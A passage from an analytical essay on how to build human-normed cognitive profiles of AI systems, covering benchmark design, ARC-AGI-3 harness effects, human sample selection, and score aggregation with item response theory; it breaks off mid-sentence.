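Some low scores in the tests described so far came from refusals, unfamiliar formats or missing notes rather than lack of ability. Burnell and colleagues try to prevent this in the first stage of their protocol, in which evaluators give a system a broad suite of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should target specific abilities, stay private, pass an independent check, and vary in format and in how difficult people find them. ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games, shows why most of these requirements matter, partly because its makers and the companies whose systems they test have argued about it in public.

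### The five requirements

A task that depends on more than its target ability can lead evaluators to diagnose the wrong weakness. In July 2026, OpenAI looked into why its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 consists of games that test how well a system explores, models its surroundings, sets goals and plans. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Much of the apparent weakness in planning therefore came from losing earlier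 reasoning and moves. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests of a newer model.

Tasks should be held out to prevent contamination, but the two earlier ARC benchmarks show that keeping them private may not be enough. Both consist of coloured-grid puzzles, which a model receives as numbers, and ARC Prize kept the puzzles for official scoring private. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize researchers noticed that the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches the ARC colour code, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC. The researchers conclude in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that ARC data is well represented in the model.

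This doesn't prove that anyone leaked the private puzzles. ARC Prize's researchers suspect a less direct form of contamination, in which a developer has a model invent puzzles like the public ones, solve them and check the answers, then trains it on the successful reasoning. After millions of such puzzles, little in the private ones would be new to the model. The researchers propose making private tasks different in kind from anything public.

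Private tasks also become less private with use, because testing a commercial model usually means sending them to its developer's servers. ARC Prize calls the set it uses for this "semi-private". It requires developers to agree not to retain the data, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also compares scores on public and semi-private tasks, but the results are hard to interpret. In ARC-AGI-3, the public games are harder, so a model should do better on the semi-private ones. However, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. Exposure to the public games could explain the difference, but so could chance, since ARC Prize runs each test only once.

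Independent verification guards against errors and selective reporting by developers. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the news site TNW, describes a recent case. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score of a rival model, Claude Fable 5.1, on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. The changes may be innocent, because scores often shift in the last hours before a launch as companies settle the model version and test setup. But readers could not tell from the announcement which figures to trust.

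Burnell and colleagues want a third party to audit both the tasks and the results. ARC Prize partly meets this requirement because it is independent of the developers, runs the official tests itself and publishes replays of the games. But it also writes the tasks, and its academic panel reviews its methods rather than individual results. An outside auditor might have asked, for instance, why each of the 12 results ARC Prize published for Astra cost more than $17,000 when its policy caps a semi-private run at $10,000.

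The fourth requirement is varied difficulty, because tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines. In March 2026, people could solve every ARC-AGI-3 environment, while the leading AI systems scored below 1%. A suite of only expert exam questions would have missed this weakness. But a suite also needs tasks that are hard for the best systems. By late November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed six entries above 96% on ARC-AGI-3, too close to the maximum score for the benchmark to distinguish them well.

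Finally, tasks should vary in structure and format, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower a score. For example, the model Qwen3-VL-8B did far worse on school maths problems given as images than on the same problems given as text, so its score on the images was too low. Scores can also be too high. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on an ARC-AGI-3 environment that was already known, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. If every task had resembled the first, evaluators would have greatly overestimated the system.

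ARC Prize's researchers have a practical way to check that two environments are different enough. They write a program that solves each one, with lengths $L_A$ and $L_B$, and look for a single program that solves both, with length $L_{AB}$. The environments are probably too similar if

$$L_{AB} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,(L_A + L_B).$$

If two environments each need 200 lines of code and one program of 180 lines solves both, they share most of their logic. The check would also be useful for other tasks, at least those that a short program can solve. It detects shared structure but not shared format. All the ARC-AGI-3 games use a 64-by-64 grid, 16 colours and a few simple actions, so ARC-AGI-3 would need other tests alongside it to meet the fifth requirement.

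### Where benchmarks already exist

Burnell and colleagues find many useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, which is one part of memory. They see large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They don't place generation, reasoning or executive functions in either group, so their paper only partly shows what evaluators still need to build.

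Even in the well-covered areas, many of the best tests are public, and a partly private test can still fail another requirement. For example, the paper cites Cheng and colleagues' test of factual recall as a useful benchmark, but that test contains only hard questions with answers in Wikipedia, which cover a narrow range of world knowledge.

### Why the framework tests whole systems

Evaluators also have to decide what they are testing. They used to test a model on its own, but most people now use a model with instructions, tools and other software, and sometimes with other AI systems the model can call. Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including any built-in tools.

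One of Google DeepMind's reasons for testing the whole system is that developers often don't disclose how it works inside, and its parts may be hard to separate. For example, if a chatbot looks things up before answering, an outside evaluator may have no way to switch that off. Another reason is that results for the bare model would not show how the system performs in use. The researchers also point out that the human brain has specialized parts, and we call people intelligent without testing each part separately.

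The comparison with the brain is the weakest of these reasons, because a developer can replace a harness in an afternoon but a person cannot exchange parts of their brain between tests. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty. If evaluators test whole systems, the intelligence they attribute to a model depends on the software around it, which is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

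Tools can also change what a task measures. Suppose an evaluator wants to test memory for historical events and asks when the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years' War. A system that remembers the date and a system that searches the web will both answer 1648, but the second has shown only that it can search. Burnell and colleagues leave evaluators to settle such cases test by test. Their one general rule is that people in the comparison group should have the same tools as the AI systems.

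### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can depend on the harness. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published on the day of the model's release, reports scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter. The scores depend on how many actions a system needs compared with people who completed the same level.

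The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes to carry forward, but it has to decide what to put in them. The adapter uses features that the developer designed for its own model. For Astra, it preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. If Astra works out that a blue tile opens a gate, the adapter keeps that reasoning available for the next move, while under the Standard harness Astra has it only if it made a note.

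The two scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, but that hardly affects the comparison. At maximum effort, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. With effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Astra did better using the adapter at "none" than using the Standard harness at maximum effort. This is puzzling if the benefit comes from preserving reasoning, since a model set to "none" should have little reasoning to preserve. Compaction may account for much of the improvement, but ARC Prize did not publish separate results for compaction and preserved reasoning.

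The adapter also saved money and tokens. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run. When Astra solved a game at the same effort setting with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. With the Standard harness, Astra evidently spent a lot of effort working things out again.

The gap has persisted in newer models. The table includes the December 2026 results that Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* for GPT-6.2 Astra and two rival models.

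| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7%* |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

*This figure comes from ARC Prize's results page, which does not label the harness. It is so far above the Standard score that it presumably came from an adapter.

The choice of harness changes which model comes first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points with the Standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads slightly with the adapter. The gap between harnesses also varies by model, from about 17 points for Fable 5.2 to 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. Using the same interface may therefore not be equally fair to every model. Some models may depend more on features that the Standard harness lacks, or they may be worse at taking notes.

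According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July experiment by saying that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. OpenAI argued that tests should match real use, and that its adapter settings are the ones it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and treats them as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

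### What a profile would describe

If a harness can change a score by 37 points, a profile headed "GPT-6 Astra" is incomplete unless it also names the harness, the tools and the reasoning setting, because it describes that combination. Under the whole-system approach, the adapter score is more relevant for people who use Astra in ChatGPT or Codex. A business that connects the same model to its own software without those features might get results closer to the Standard score.

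One company may develop the model and another the rest of the system. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia. A profile based on that result would describe the model and harness together, so crediting it to Claude Opus 5 alone would be misleading.

The adapter doesn't closely resemble the calculator in the analogy. A calculator does the arithmetic for its user, while preserved reasoning is the model's own work. The people who took part in ARC Prize's tests had no scratch pad, but they could remember what they had been thinking from one move to the next. In that respect, the adapter is closer than the Standard harness to the conditions people were tested under. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness too, which is reasonable. But a system that fails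 with that harness may be bad at taking notes rather than at learning the game.

A code interpreter is more like a calculator. ARC Prize tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run programs. For one maze game, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter. The line between model and tools is still not clear-cut here, because Astra wrote the programs itself.

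The choice of harness doesn't change every conclusion. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's, both below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

### A rule on tools

Under Burnell and colleagues' rule, people and machines get the same tools. This makes the two groups comparable, but it doesn't make one AI system comparable with another. A memory test also still wouldn't be valid if both groups could search the web.

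Evaluators should fix one configuration before testing and use it for all ten faculties. Otherwise a developer could pick the best harness for each faculty, and the profile would describe a system that nobody can use. The AGI Society made a similar point about the claims for Astra. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, came from a more capable internal model, so it was not evidence of what Astra could do. The configuration should also contain nothing built for the test tasks, because Claude Opus 4.6 did badly when its hand-built harness was used on an unfamiliar game.

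Within that configuration, evaluators could switch off a tool for a particular task but never add one. They should switch a tool off when it substitutes for the faculty they want to test. Web search would be off when testing historical memory, but could stay on for a problem-solving task that involves finding and comparing sources. ARC Prize is stricter. It leaves extra tools off by default and declares any exception, and it rules out web search partly because a model's searches could leak the private tasks.

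Some systems will have tools that an evaluator cannot switch off, but the evaluator may be able to change the task instead. For example, they could teach the system the history of an invented country and ask about it a week later, since no search engine would have the answers. This would test memory for new information, but not the system's existing knowledge of real history. It would be better to leave that part of the profile blank than to report a search score as memory.

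Evaluators should publish two scores where they can, one with a common minimal harness and one for the system as people use it. They should label each score and compare systems only under the same condition. Many reports of Astra's launch, including TNW's, compared its 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

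## The human comparison group

In the second stage of their protocol, Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (equivalent to a US high-school degree). Participants should get the same instructions, examples (if any), response format and tools as the AI system.

### Who belongs in the sample

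Burnell and colleagues want to sample widely because they are interested in the full range of human ability. But they leave out children and adults with less schooling because they also want to know how well a system would do in real situations, which call on knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through formal education. DeepMind's earlier Levels of AGI instead compares systems with skilled adults, and Hendrycks and colleagues compare them with a well-educated adult.

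The choice of comparison group can greatly change the result. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly high-income countries, tests adults' literacy on a 500-point scale. Its *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information-processing skills among adults* gives the share of people aged 25 to 64 who in 2023 reached 276 points, the level at which they can interpret long or complex texts. Suppose an AI system took the same test and scored exactly 276.

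| Comparison group | Percentile of a score of 276 |
|---|---|
| Adults without upper secondary education | 88 |
| All adults | 58 |
| Adults with at least upper secondary education | about 50 |
| University and college graduates | 40 |
| Specialists (invented figures) | about 10 |

The third row is an estimate. If a fifth of adults lack upper secondary education, the share of the others who score below 276 is (58 − 0.2 × 88) / 0.8, or about 50%. The last row is for a hypothetical group of professional editors with an average score of 320 and a standard deviation of 35. The same system therefore scores above the median for all adults, near the median for DeepMind's proposed sample, and below the median for graduates.

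The education requirement makes the standard harder to meet, which is reasonable for judging whether a system can do skilled work. It fits less well with the hypothesis that a system with a serious weakness will fail at tasks "most humans can perform", since many of those humans did not finish school. Education probably matters much less for some faculties than for others. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested 407 people on coloured-grid puzzles and found no clear link between performance and any background factor they recorded for everyone, including occupation and technical experience. But all the participants had volunteered for a 90-minute session of puzzles, so people who dislike puzzles were probably missing.

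Specialists make sense as a comparison group for a narrower question. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, used 24 researchers with direct experience of the problems. Each was first paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. A system that falls short of this baseline might still outperform nearly everyone in DeepMind's sample.

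### How many people are needed

Burnell and colleagues do not say how large the sample should be. A percentile estimated from a sample has a standard error of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the share of people the system outscores and $n$ is the number of people tested. A 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times this. If a system outscores 50 of 100 people, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so its true percentile could plausibly be anywhere from 40 to 60.

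| People tested | Margin of error at the median | Expected number above the true 99th percentile | Chance that nobody is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | ±28 points | 0.1 | 89% |
| 50 | ±14 points | 0.5 | 61% |
| 100 | ±10 points | 1 | 37% |
| 300 | ±6 points | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000 | ±3 points | 10 | under 0.01% |

The last column matters because one of the profiles Burnell and colleagues describe is a system at the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. Each person in a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of being below the true 99th percentile, so the chance that all of them are below it is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37%. If they are all below it, a system could beat the whole sample without reaching the top 1% of the population.

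If a system's true percentile, written as a fraction, is $q$, the chance that it outscores all $n$ people in a sample is $q^n$. For 100 people, this chance is below 5% when $q$ is below about 0.97. Outscoring all 100 therefore supports a claim to the 97th percentile. To support a claim to the 99th, the system would have to outscore 299 people. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but preferred the 99th percentile because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. With only 100 people, the choice makes little difference, because the estimate of the 99th percentile also depends on one or two people's scores.

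A sample of about 1,000 people would be a reasonable minimum. If each of the ten faculties took an hour to test, that would be 10,000 hours of testing. Paying participants would cost $150,000 at $15 an hour, a common rate for online studies, or roughly $770,000 to $930,000 before bonuses at the rates ARC Prize paid for testing in person. A company like Google could easily afford either sum, but many university groups could not.

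The formula also assumes a random sample. A thousand volunteers from one website would give a precise estimate for the kind of person who uses that website, but adding more volunteers from there would not make the estimate accurate for anyone else.

### What existing human baselines measure

Most existing baselines fall well short of this. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites reviews that found small or convenience samples, people and models tested on different items, and no reporting of uncertainty. *AwarenessBench* (2026), for example, tested 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a test of social behaviour in games, planned to use 50 online workers, whom its documentation describes as a convenience sample that cannot support estimates for the population.

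Some cognitive benchmarks have no human data, and their answer keys may not match what people think. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people a sample of questions from nine benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgement. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. One item labels the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. A system trained to reproduce such labels could reach a high percentile in social cognition by giving answers that most people disagree with. Testing people would at least show evaluators which answer keys to check.

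A study can also have many participants overall but few for each task. ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public for *ARC-AGI-3*, but only ten people tried each environment. An environment qualified if at least two of them solved it completely, so the finding that humans can solve every environment doesn't mean that a typical person can. For each level, ARC Prize uses the middle performer among those who completed it as the human baseline. If four out of ten people finish, that is the third-best, who did better than seven of the ten who tried.

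In the results from Chollet and colleagues, the human score also depends heavily on the choice of statistic. Each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people, which gives a human score of 100%, but people solved only 66% of the individual test grids they attempted. A system that solved 80% would be below "human level" by the first measure and above it by the second. Percentiles avoid this ambiguity because they use the whole distribution of scores, but they require many people to complete the same tasks, or a statistical method for linking different sets of tasks.

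### Giving people and machines the same test

People and AI systems get the same instructions because researchers often guess wrongly about how people would respond to them. An earlier study found that language models did about as well with misleading or irrelevant instructions as with proper ones. Its researchers doubted that the models understood instructions as people do, because they assumed people would do much better with proper instructions. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), another team ran the same experiment on people and concluded that researchers' intuitions about human behaviour are often wrong.

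It is harder to have people and models answer in the same format. *GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace decisions, gave both groups the same instructions, but people answered with buttons and models had to write structured computer text. This difference probably improves the comparison, because few adults can write such text reliably and the test isn't meant to measure formatting skill. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) had 50 people play a graphical game in person and gave the models a text version. This difference could affect the result, since a picture may make some information easier to notice. Evaluators could check by also giving some people the text version.

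Taken literally, the rule on tools would let people use AI, because some AI systems can call other AI systems. The percentile would then compare an AI system with people who may be using that same system. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used a human baseline of 424 people who could use the internet and AI tools, provided they did not rely exclusively on AI. This may suit a study of how people and AI work together, but a cognitive profile needs people who work without AI, so evaluators should make an exception to the rule and bar people from using AI tools.

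### Effort, fatigue and hidden AI use

People who are bored or tired score below their ability, which makes the AI look better. Suppose a system is truly at the median, but a tenth of the sample clicks at random and scores below it. The system then outscores that tenth and half of the other 90%, so it appears to be at the 55th percentile.

Fatigue is a particular problem for a suite that covers ten faculties. Participants in *AwarenessBench* were paid $70 for up to five hours of questions and advised to take a break every 60 to 90 minutes. Splitting the tasks over several days would help, but some people would drop out, and those who stayed might be more conscientious than average.

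Bonuses can encourage effort, but many studies don't offer them. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviewed 97 papers on how people make decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described payment, 41 mentioned only a basic rate. Researchers usually set the rate by rule of thumb and did not explain it. Bonuses can also encourage people to rush. ARC Prize paid $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each environment solved, and a few people hurried, abandoning hard environments to look for easy ones. ARC Prize sensibly excluded their sessions, but evaluators should set exclusion rules in advance because every exclusion of weak performers raises the human standard.

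A newer problem is that online participants may have AI answer for them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short survey about drones and privacy in mid-2025 and recorded what people copied, pasted and typed. They suspected AI use by 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics, and by 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. If all those participants outscored an AI system that truly matched the human median, the system would appear to be at the 46th percentile on Prolific and the 8th on Mechanical Turk.

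The bias could also go the other way. Only 67% of suspected AI users passed a simple comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others, perhaps because the suspected users pasted in AI answers to the written questions and clicked carelessly through the rest. Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used AI, and the temptation to use it is different in an opinion survey than in a test with right answers.

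Attempts to stop participants from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they detected no use, but the drop from four suspected users to none could be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste reduced suspected AI use to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of responses were then of very low quality, such as "yes" in answer to an open question. Xu and Malkin found no participants using AI agents that operate a web browser, but such agents were not widely available then, so their figures may understate current AI use.

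Testing people in a supervised room largely solves this and makes it easier to see who is trying, but it limits the sample to people who can get there. ARC Prize, for instance, tested people for *ARC-AGI-3* at a centre in San Francisco. A representative sample would need test centres in many places, or supervisors who visit people at home.

Readers need enough detail to judge whichever method evaluators choose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, calls for developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions and any important differences from the AI's test. The same list would work for cognitive profiles if it also covered pay, exclusions and checks for AI use.

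### Whether one country can stand for everyone

Burnell and colleagues call for a demographically representative sample but do not name the population it should represent. The choice of population makes a large difference, at least for literacy. In Finland and Japan, more than 60% of adults reach 276 points, while in Chile and Portugal no more than 22% do. The system in the earlier example would be below the 40th percentile in Finland and at or above the 78th in Chile.

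The education requirement does not remove the problem, because people with the same qualification have different skills in different countries. Chilean graduates average 249 points, only nine more than Swedes who did not complete upper secondary school, according to the OECD.

A US sample would be convenient for many AI companies. Its average literacy would be close to the OECD average, at 258 points compared with 260 in the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*. But literacy varies more among Americans, with a gap of more than 160 points between the 10th and 90th percentiles, compared with an average of 140 across OECD countries. A US norm could therefore be about right near the average but inaccurate for people with very low or very high literacy. The OECD average also leaves out most of the world's people.

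A test in an unfamiliar language will also underestimate some people's abilities. Among immigrants whose parents were also born abroad, those who speak the host country's language at home average 247 points in literacy, compared with 229 for those who don't, though other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Translating a test can change how hard it is, and comparisons between languages need matched samples. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) recruited 100 people in each of three languages, but the English speakers had to live in the United States while the German and Chinese speakers could live anywhere. Any difference between these groups could therefore come from language or country of residence.

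Romero and colleagues suggest using a language model to estimate how the world's population would perform on a test. They describe a test question and the people who answered it, give the model that group's success rate, and ask what share of the world's population would answer correctly. To check the method, they had models predict a full sample's results from those of one subgroup. The predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on a set of short reasoning tests, and by 12 to 16 on international school tests in mathematics and science, where the errors grew with cultural distance. Nobody can check the global estimates directly, because no one has tested a representative sample of the world's population. A norm for all of humanity would also include babies and people with dementia, which Romero and colleagues acknowledge may make "human level" easier for AI to reach.

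A norm based on people from one country is safest to use only for that country. Evaluators could test people in several countries and publish an AI system's percentile against each sample, which would also show which faculties need separate norms. Differences between countries might be small for judging loudness and large for social cognition, where expected behaviour varies.

Norms also go out of date. The OECD reports that average literacy among adults with upper secondary education fell by 12 points over about a decade. If scores have a standard deviation of 55 points, that drop would move a system from the 50th percentile to about the 59th, even if it had not improved.

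## From test scores to a cognitive profile

In the third stage of the protocol, after people and AI systems have taken the same tests, evaluators work out each system's percentile on the human range for each of ten faculties. To do this, they first need an overall score for every person and system on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues don't specify how to calculate that score, and the choice can change the profile a good deal.

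### A worked example

Suppose evaluators test memory with three tasks, and 1,000 adults and one AI system complete all of them. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Task | Human average | Human standard deviation | System's score | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 60% | 10 | 85% | +2.5 |
| Remembering events after a week | 70% | 10 | 70% | 0 |
| Doing postponed tasks on time | 60% | 25 | 35% | −1.0 |

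The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread. A standard score is the system's distance from the human average, divided by that spread.

The simplest way to combine the tasks is to average the percentages. The system averages 63.3%, the same as the human average, which puts it at about the 50th percentile. But this method gives the most weight to the task on which people's scores differ most, here the postponed tasks. If evaluators average the standard scores instead, each task counts equally and the system gets +0.5. They then calculate the same average for each person and count how many people score lower than the system. If the scores follow a normal distribution and each pair of tasks correlates at 0.4, about 740 people score lower, which puts the system at the 74th percentile.

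On a single task, +0.5 would be only the 69th percentile. Few people score far above average on all three tasks, so people's averages vary less than their scores on one task, and an average of +0.5 is at a higher percentile.

The same answers gave the 50th percentile under one method of combining scores and the 74th under another. Equal weights are a sensible default, but evaluators should choose the method before they see any results.

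Next they estimate the uncertainty. Suppose the system takes the whole memory suite ten times and its average standard score ranges from 0.3 to 0.7, which puts its percentile between 65 and 82. Repeating these steps for the other nine faculties might give the following profile, whose numbers are also invented.

| Faculty | Percentile | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 38 | 30–46 |
| Generation | 81 | 74–87 |
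| Attention | 55 | 45–65 |
| Learning | 22 | 15–30 |
| Memory | 74 | 65–82 |
| Reasoning | 93 | 89–96 |
| Metacognition | 47 | 37–57 |
| Executive functions | 60 | 52–68 |
| Problem solving | 96 | 93–98 |
| Social cognition | 58 | 49–67 |

This system is clearly below the human median in perception and learning. In attention, metacognition and social cognition, the range includes 50, so the evaluators can't tell whether the system is above or below the median.

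### Item response theory

Burnell and colleagues think a more sophisticated method, such as item response theory, could give more robust and informative scores than simple averaging. Item response theory estimates each test taker's ability and each item's difficulty together, from the full record of who got which items right. A common version gives the chance of a right answer as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}$$

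Here $\theta$ is the test taker's ability and $b$ is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. The function $\exp(x)$ is $e$ (about 2.718) raised to the power $x$. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The item's discrimination, $a$, determines how sharply the chance rises with ability. Evaluators can set the scale so that people have an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts an ability of 1 at about the 84th percentile.

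For example, a test taker with $\theta=1$ answering items with $a=1.5$ has an 82% chance of a right answer when $b=0$ and an 18% chance when $b=2$. Some papers, including *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026), also multiply $a$ by 1.702, which would raise the 82% to 93%. A published value of $a$ is therefore hard to interpret without the formula used.

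Evaluators score a system by finding the ability that best explains its answers. Suppose it gets 10 of 20 items right, and half the items have $b=0$ and half have $b=2$. An ability of 1 fits, because the model then predicts 8.2 right answers on the easier items and 1.8 on the harder ones. This puts the system at the 84th percentile. If all 20 items had $b=0$, the same 10 right answers would put it at the 50th.

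Because item response theory accounts for the difficulty of each item, people don't all have to answer the same ones. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) used data from 1,547 children, each tested on items that software chose to suit their level, and the method still placed them on a common scale. The same approach could reduce the many hours of testing needed for a human baseline across ten faculties.

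*Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory* (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016), an early study of AI and people, found that the method works roughly as intended. About 1,000 online workers judged whether the second sentence in each of 180 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers then scored a neural network on a scale built from the workers' answers. On easy pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, the network was 96.5% accurate but only at the 45th percentile, because people found them easy too. On harder contradictions, it was 78.9% accurate and at the 96th percentile.

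The accuracy figures cover more items than the percentiles, so the two don't match exactly. The comparison between easy and hard versions of the same judgement is more convincing. For contradictions, accuracy fell from 87.9% to 78.9% on the harder pairs, while the percentile barely changed, from 94 to 96. But the method let Lalor and colleagues keep only 124 of the 180 pairs. They had to drop one whole category of harder pairs because no suitable model fitted people's answers.

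Item response theory also needs many different test takers to estimate the items' properties. Takayama and Shimizu point out that asking one model the same question repeatedly reduces noise but does not add a new test taker. There are far fewer distinct models than people, so a large human sample is the natural source for these estimates. But using the estimates to score an AI system assumes that the items work the same way for machines as for people.

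### Items that are hard for people and easy for machines

That assumption can fail badly. On a test with two kinds of item, one easy for people ($b=-1$) and one hard ($b=1$), all with $a=1.5$, a person of average ability would get about 82% of the easy items and 18% of the hard ones right. An AI system might have the opposite results, with 18% of the easy items and 82% of the hard ones right.

| Items used to score the system | Estimated ability | Percentile |
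|---|---|---|
| Easy items only | −2 | 2 |
| Both kinds equally | 0 | 50 |
| Hard items only | +2 | 98 |

All three versions would give the same ability estimate for the average person, but the system's percentile depends almost entirely on which items the evaluators chose. These numbers are invented and extreme, but real models show the same problem to a lesser degree.

Tan and colleagues compared the children with a range of models that process images and text. Within each type of task, the items that were hard for children were only slightly more likely to be hard for models. For example, children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions. The children also found it easier to mentally rotate flat shapes than solid ones, while the models did better on the solid ones. The rotation result is weak evidence, though, because all the models scored close to chance on that task.

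Some capable models can solve items that people get wrong. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models generally did better on the puzzles that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. The researchers inspected those puzzles and could not find a single cause.

Difficulty may also depend on different things for people and machines. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), five French speakers answered questions on the topics on which models did worst. Their scores fell gradually from the beginner to the expert questions, while the models stayed close to guessing at every level. This may be because a question's difficulty for a model depends on how much the model's training data covers the topic. If so, a beginner's question about an obscure topic could be hard for a model but easy for anyone who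 knows the topic.

Going back to simple averages would not help, because the imaginary system's average also depends on the mix of items. An advantage of item response theory is that evaluators can check the assumption by sorting the items from easiest to hardest for humans and seeing whether the system's success rate falls steadily. If it does, one number is a fair summary. If the rate is flat or rises, they should report the different kinds of item separately.

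### The paper's three patterns

Burnell and colleagues give three examples of what a profile might look like:

- The system is below the human median in one or more faculties. They expect it to struggle in at least some real situations.
- The system is above the median in all ten faculties. They expect it to do well in many real situations.
- The system is at the 99th percentile in all ten. They conclude that it can match almost anyone in the sample, but want further scrutiny because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

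The invented system above fits the first pattern, even though it outperforms more than 90% of people in reasoning and problem solving.

The paper is inconsistent about the third pattern. The text defines it by the 99th percentile, but the caption of the chart it refers to describes a system that outperforms the best person in the sample in every faculty. In a sample of 1,000, a system at the 99th percentile could still score below ten people in each faculty, possibly a different ten each time. Since Burnell and colleagues preferred the 99th percentile to the maximum, the chart is best read as an example that exceeds the definition's threshold.

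### Ten medians are not one median

According to the paper, a system in the second pattern can "match the cognitive capabilities of at least 50% of the human sample". This is true of each faculty separately, but the system usually doesn't match half the people in every faculty at once, because the half it matches in memory is not the same half it matches in attention.

How much the above-median halves overlap depends on how strongly the faculties correlate. If the faculties are independent, the chance of being above the median in all ten is ½ multiplied by itself ten times, or 1 in 1,024. If the scores are normally distributed and correlate at 0.5, the chance is 1 in 11.

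In a simple model, each of a person's scores is the sum of a part $S$ shared by all ten faculties and a part $e_i$ specific to faculty $i$. If all these parts are independent and have the same distribution, symmetric around zero, any two scores correlate at 0.5. The person is above the median in every faculty when $S+e_i>0$ for all ten, which means that $-S$ is smaller than every $e_i$. Since $-S$ and the ten $e_i$ are independent and have the same distribution, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance of being above the median in every faculty is 1/11.

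For other positive correlations, Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo (2020), in *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex*, give a general formula:

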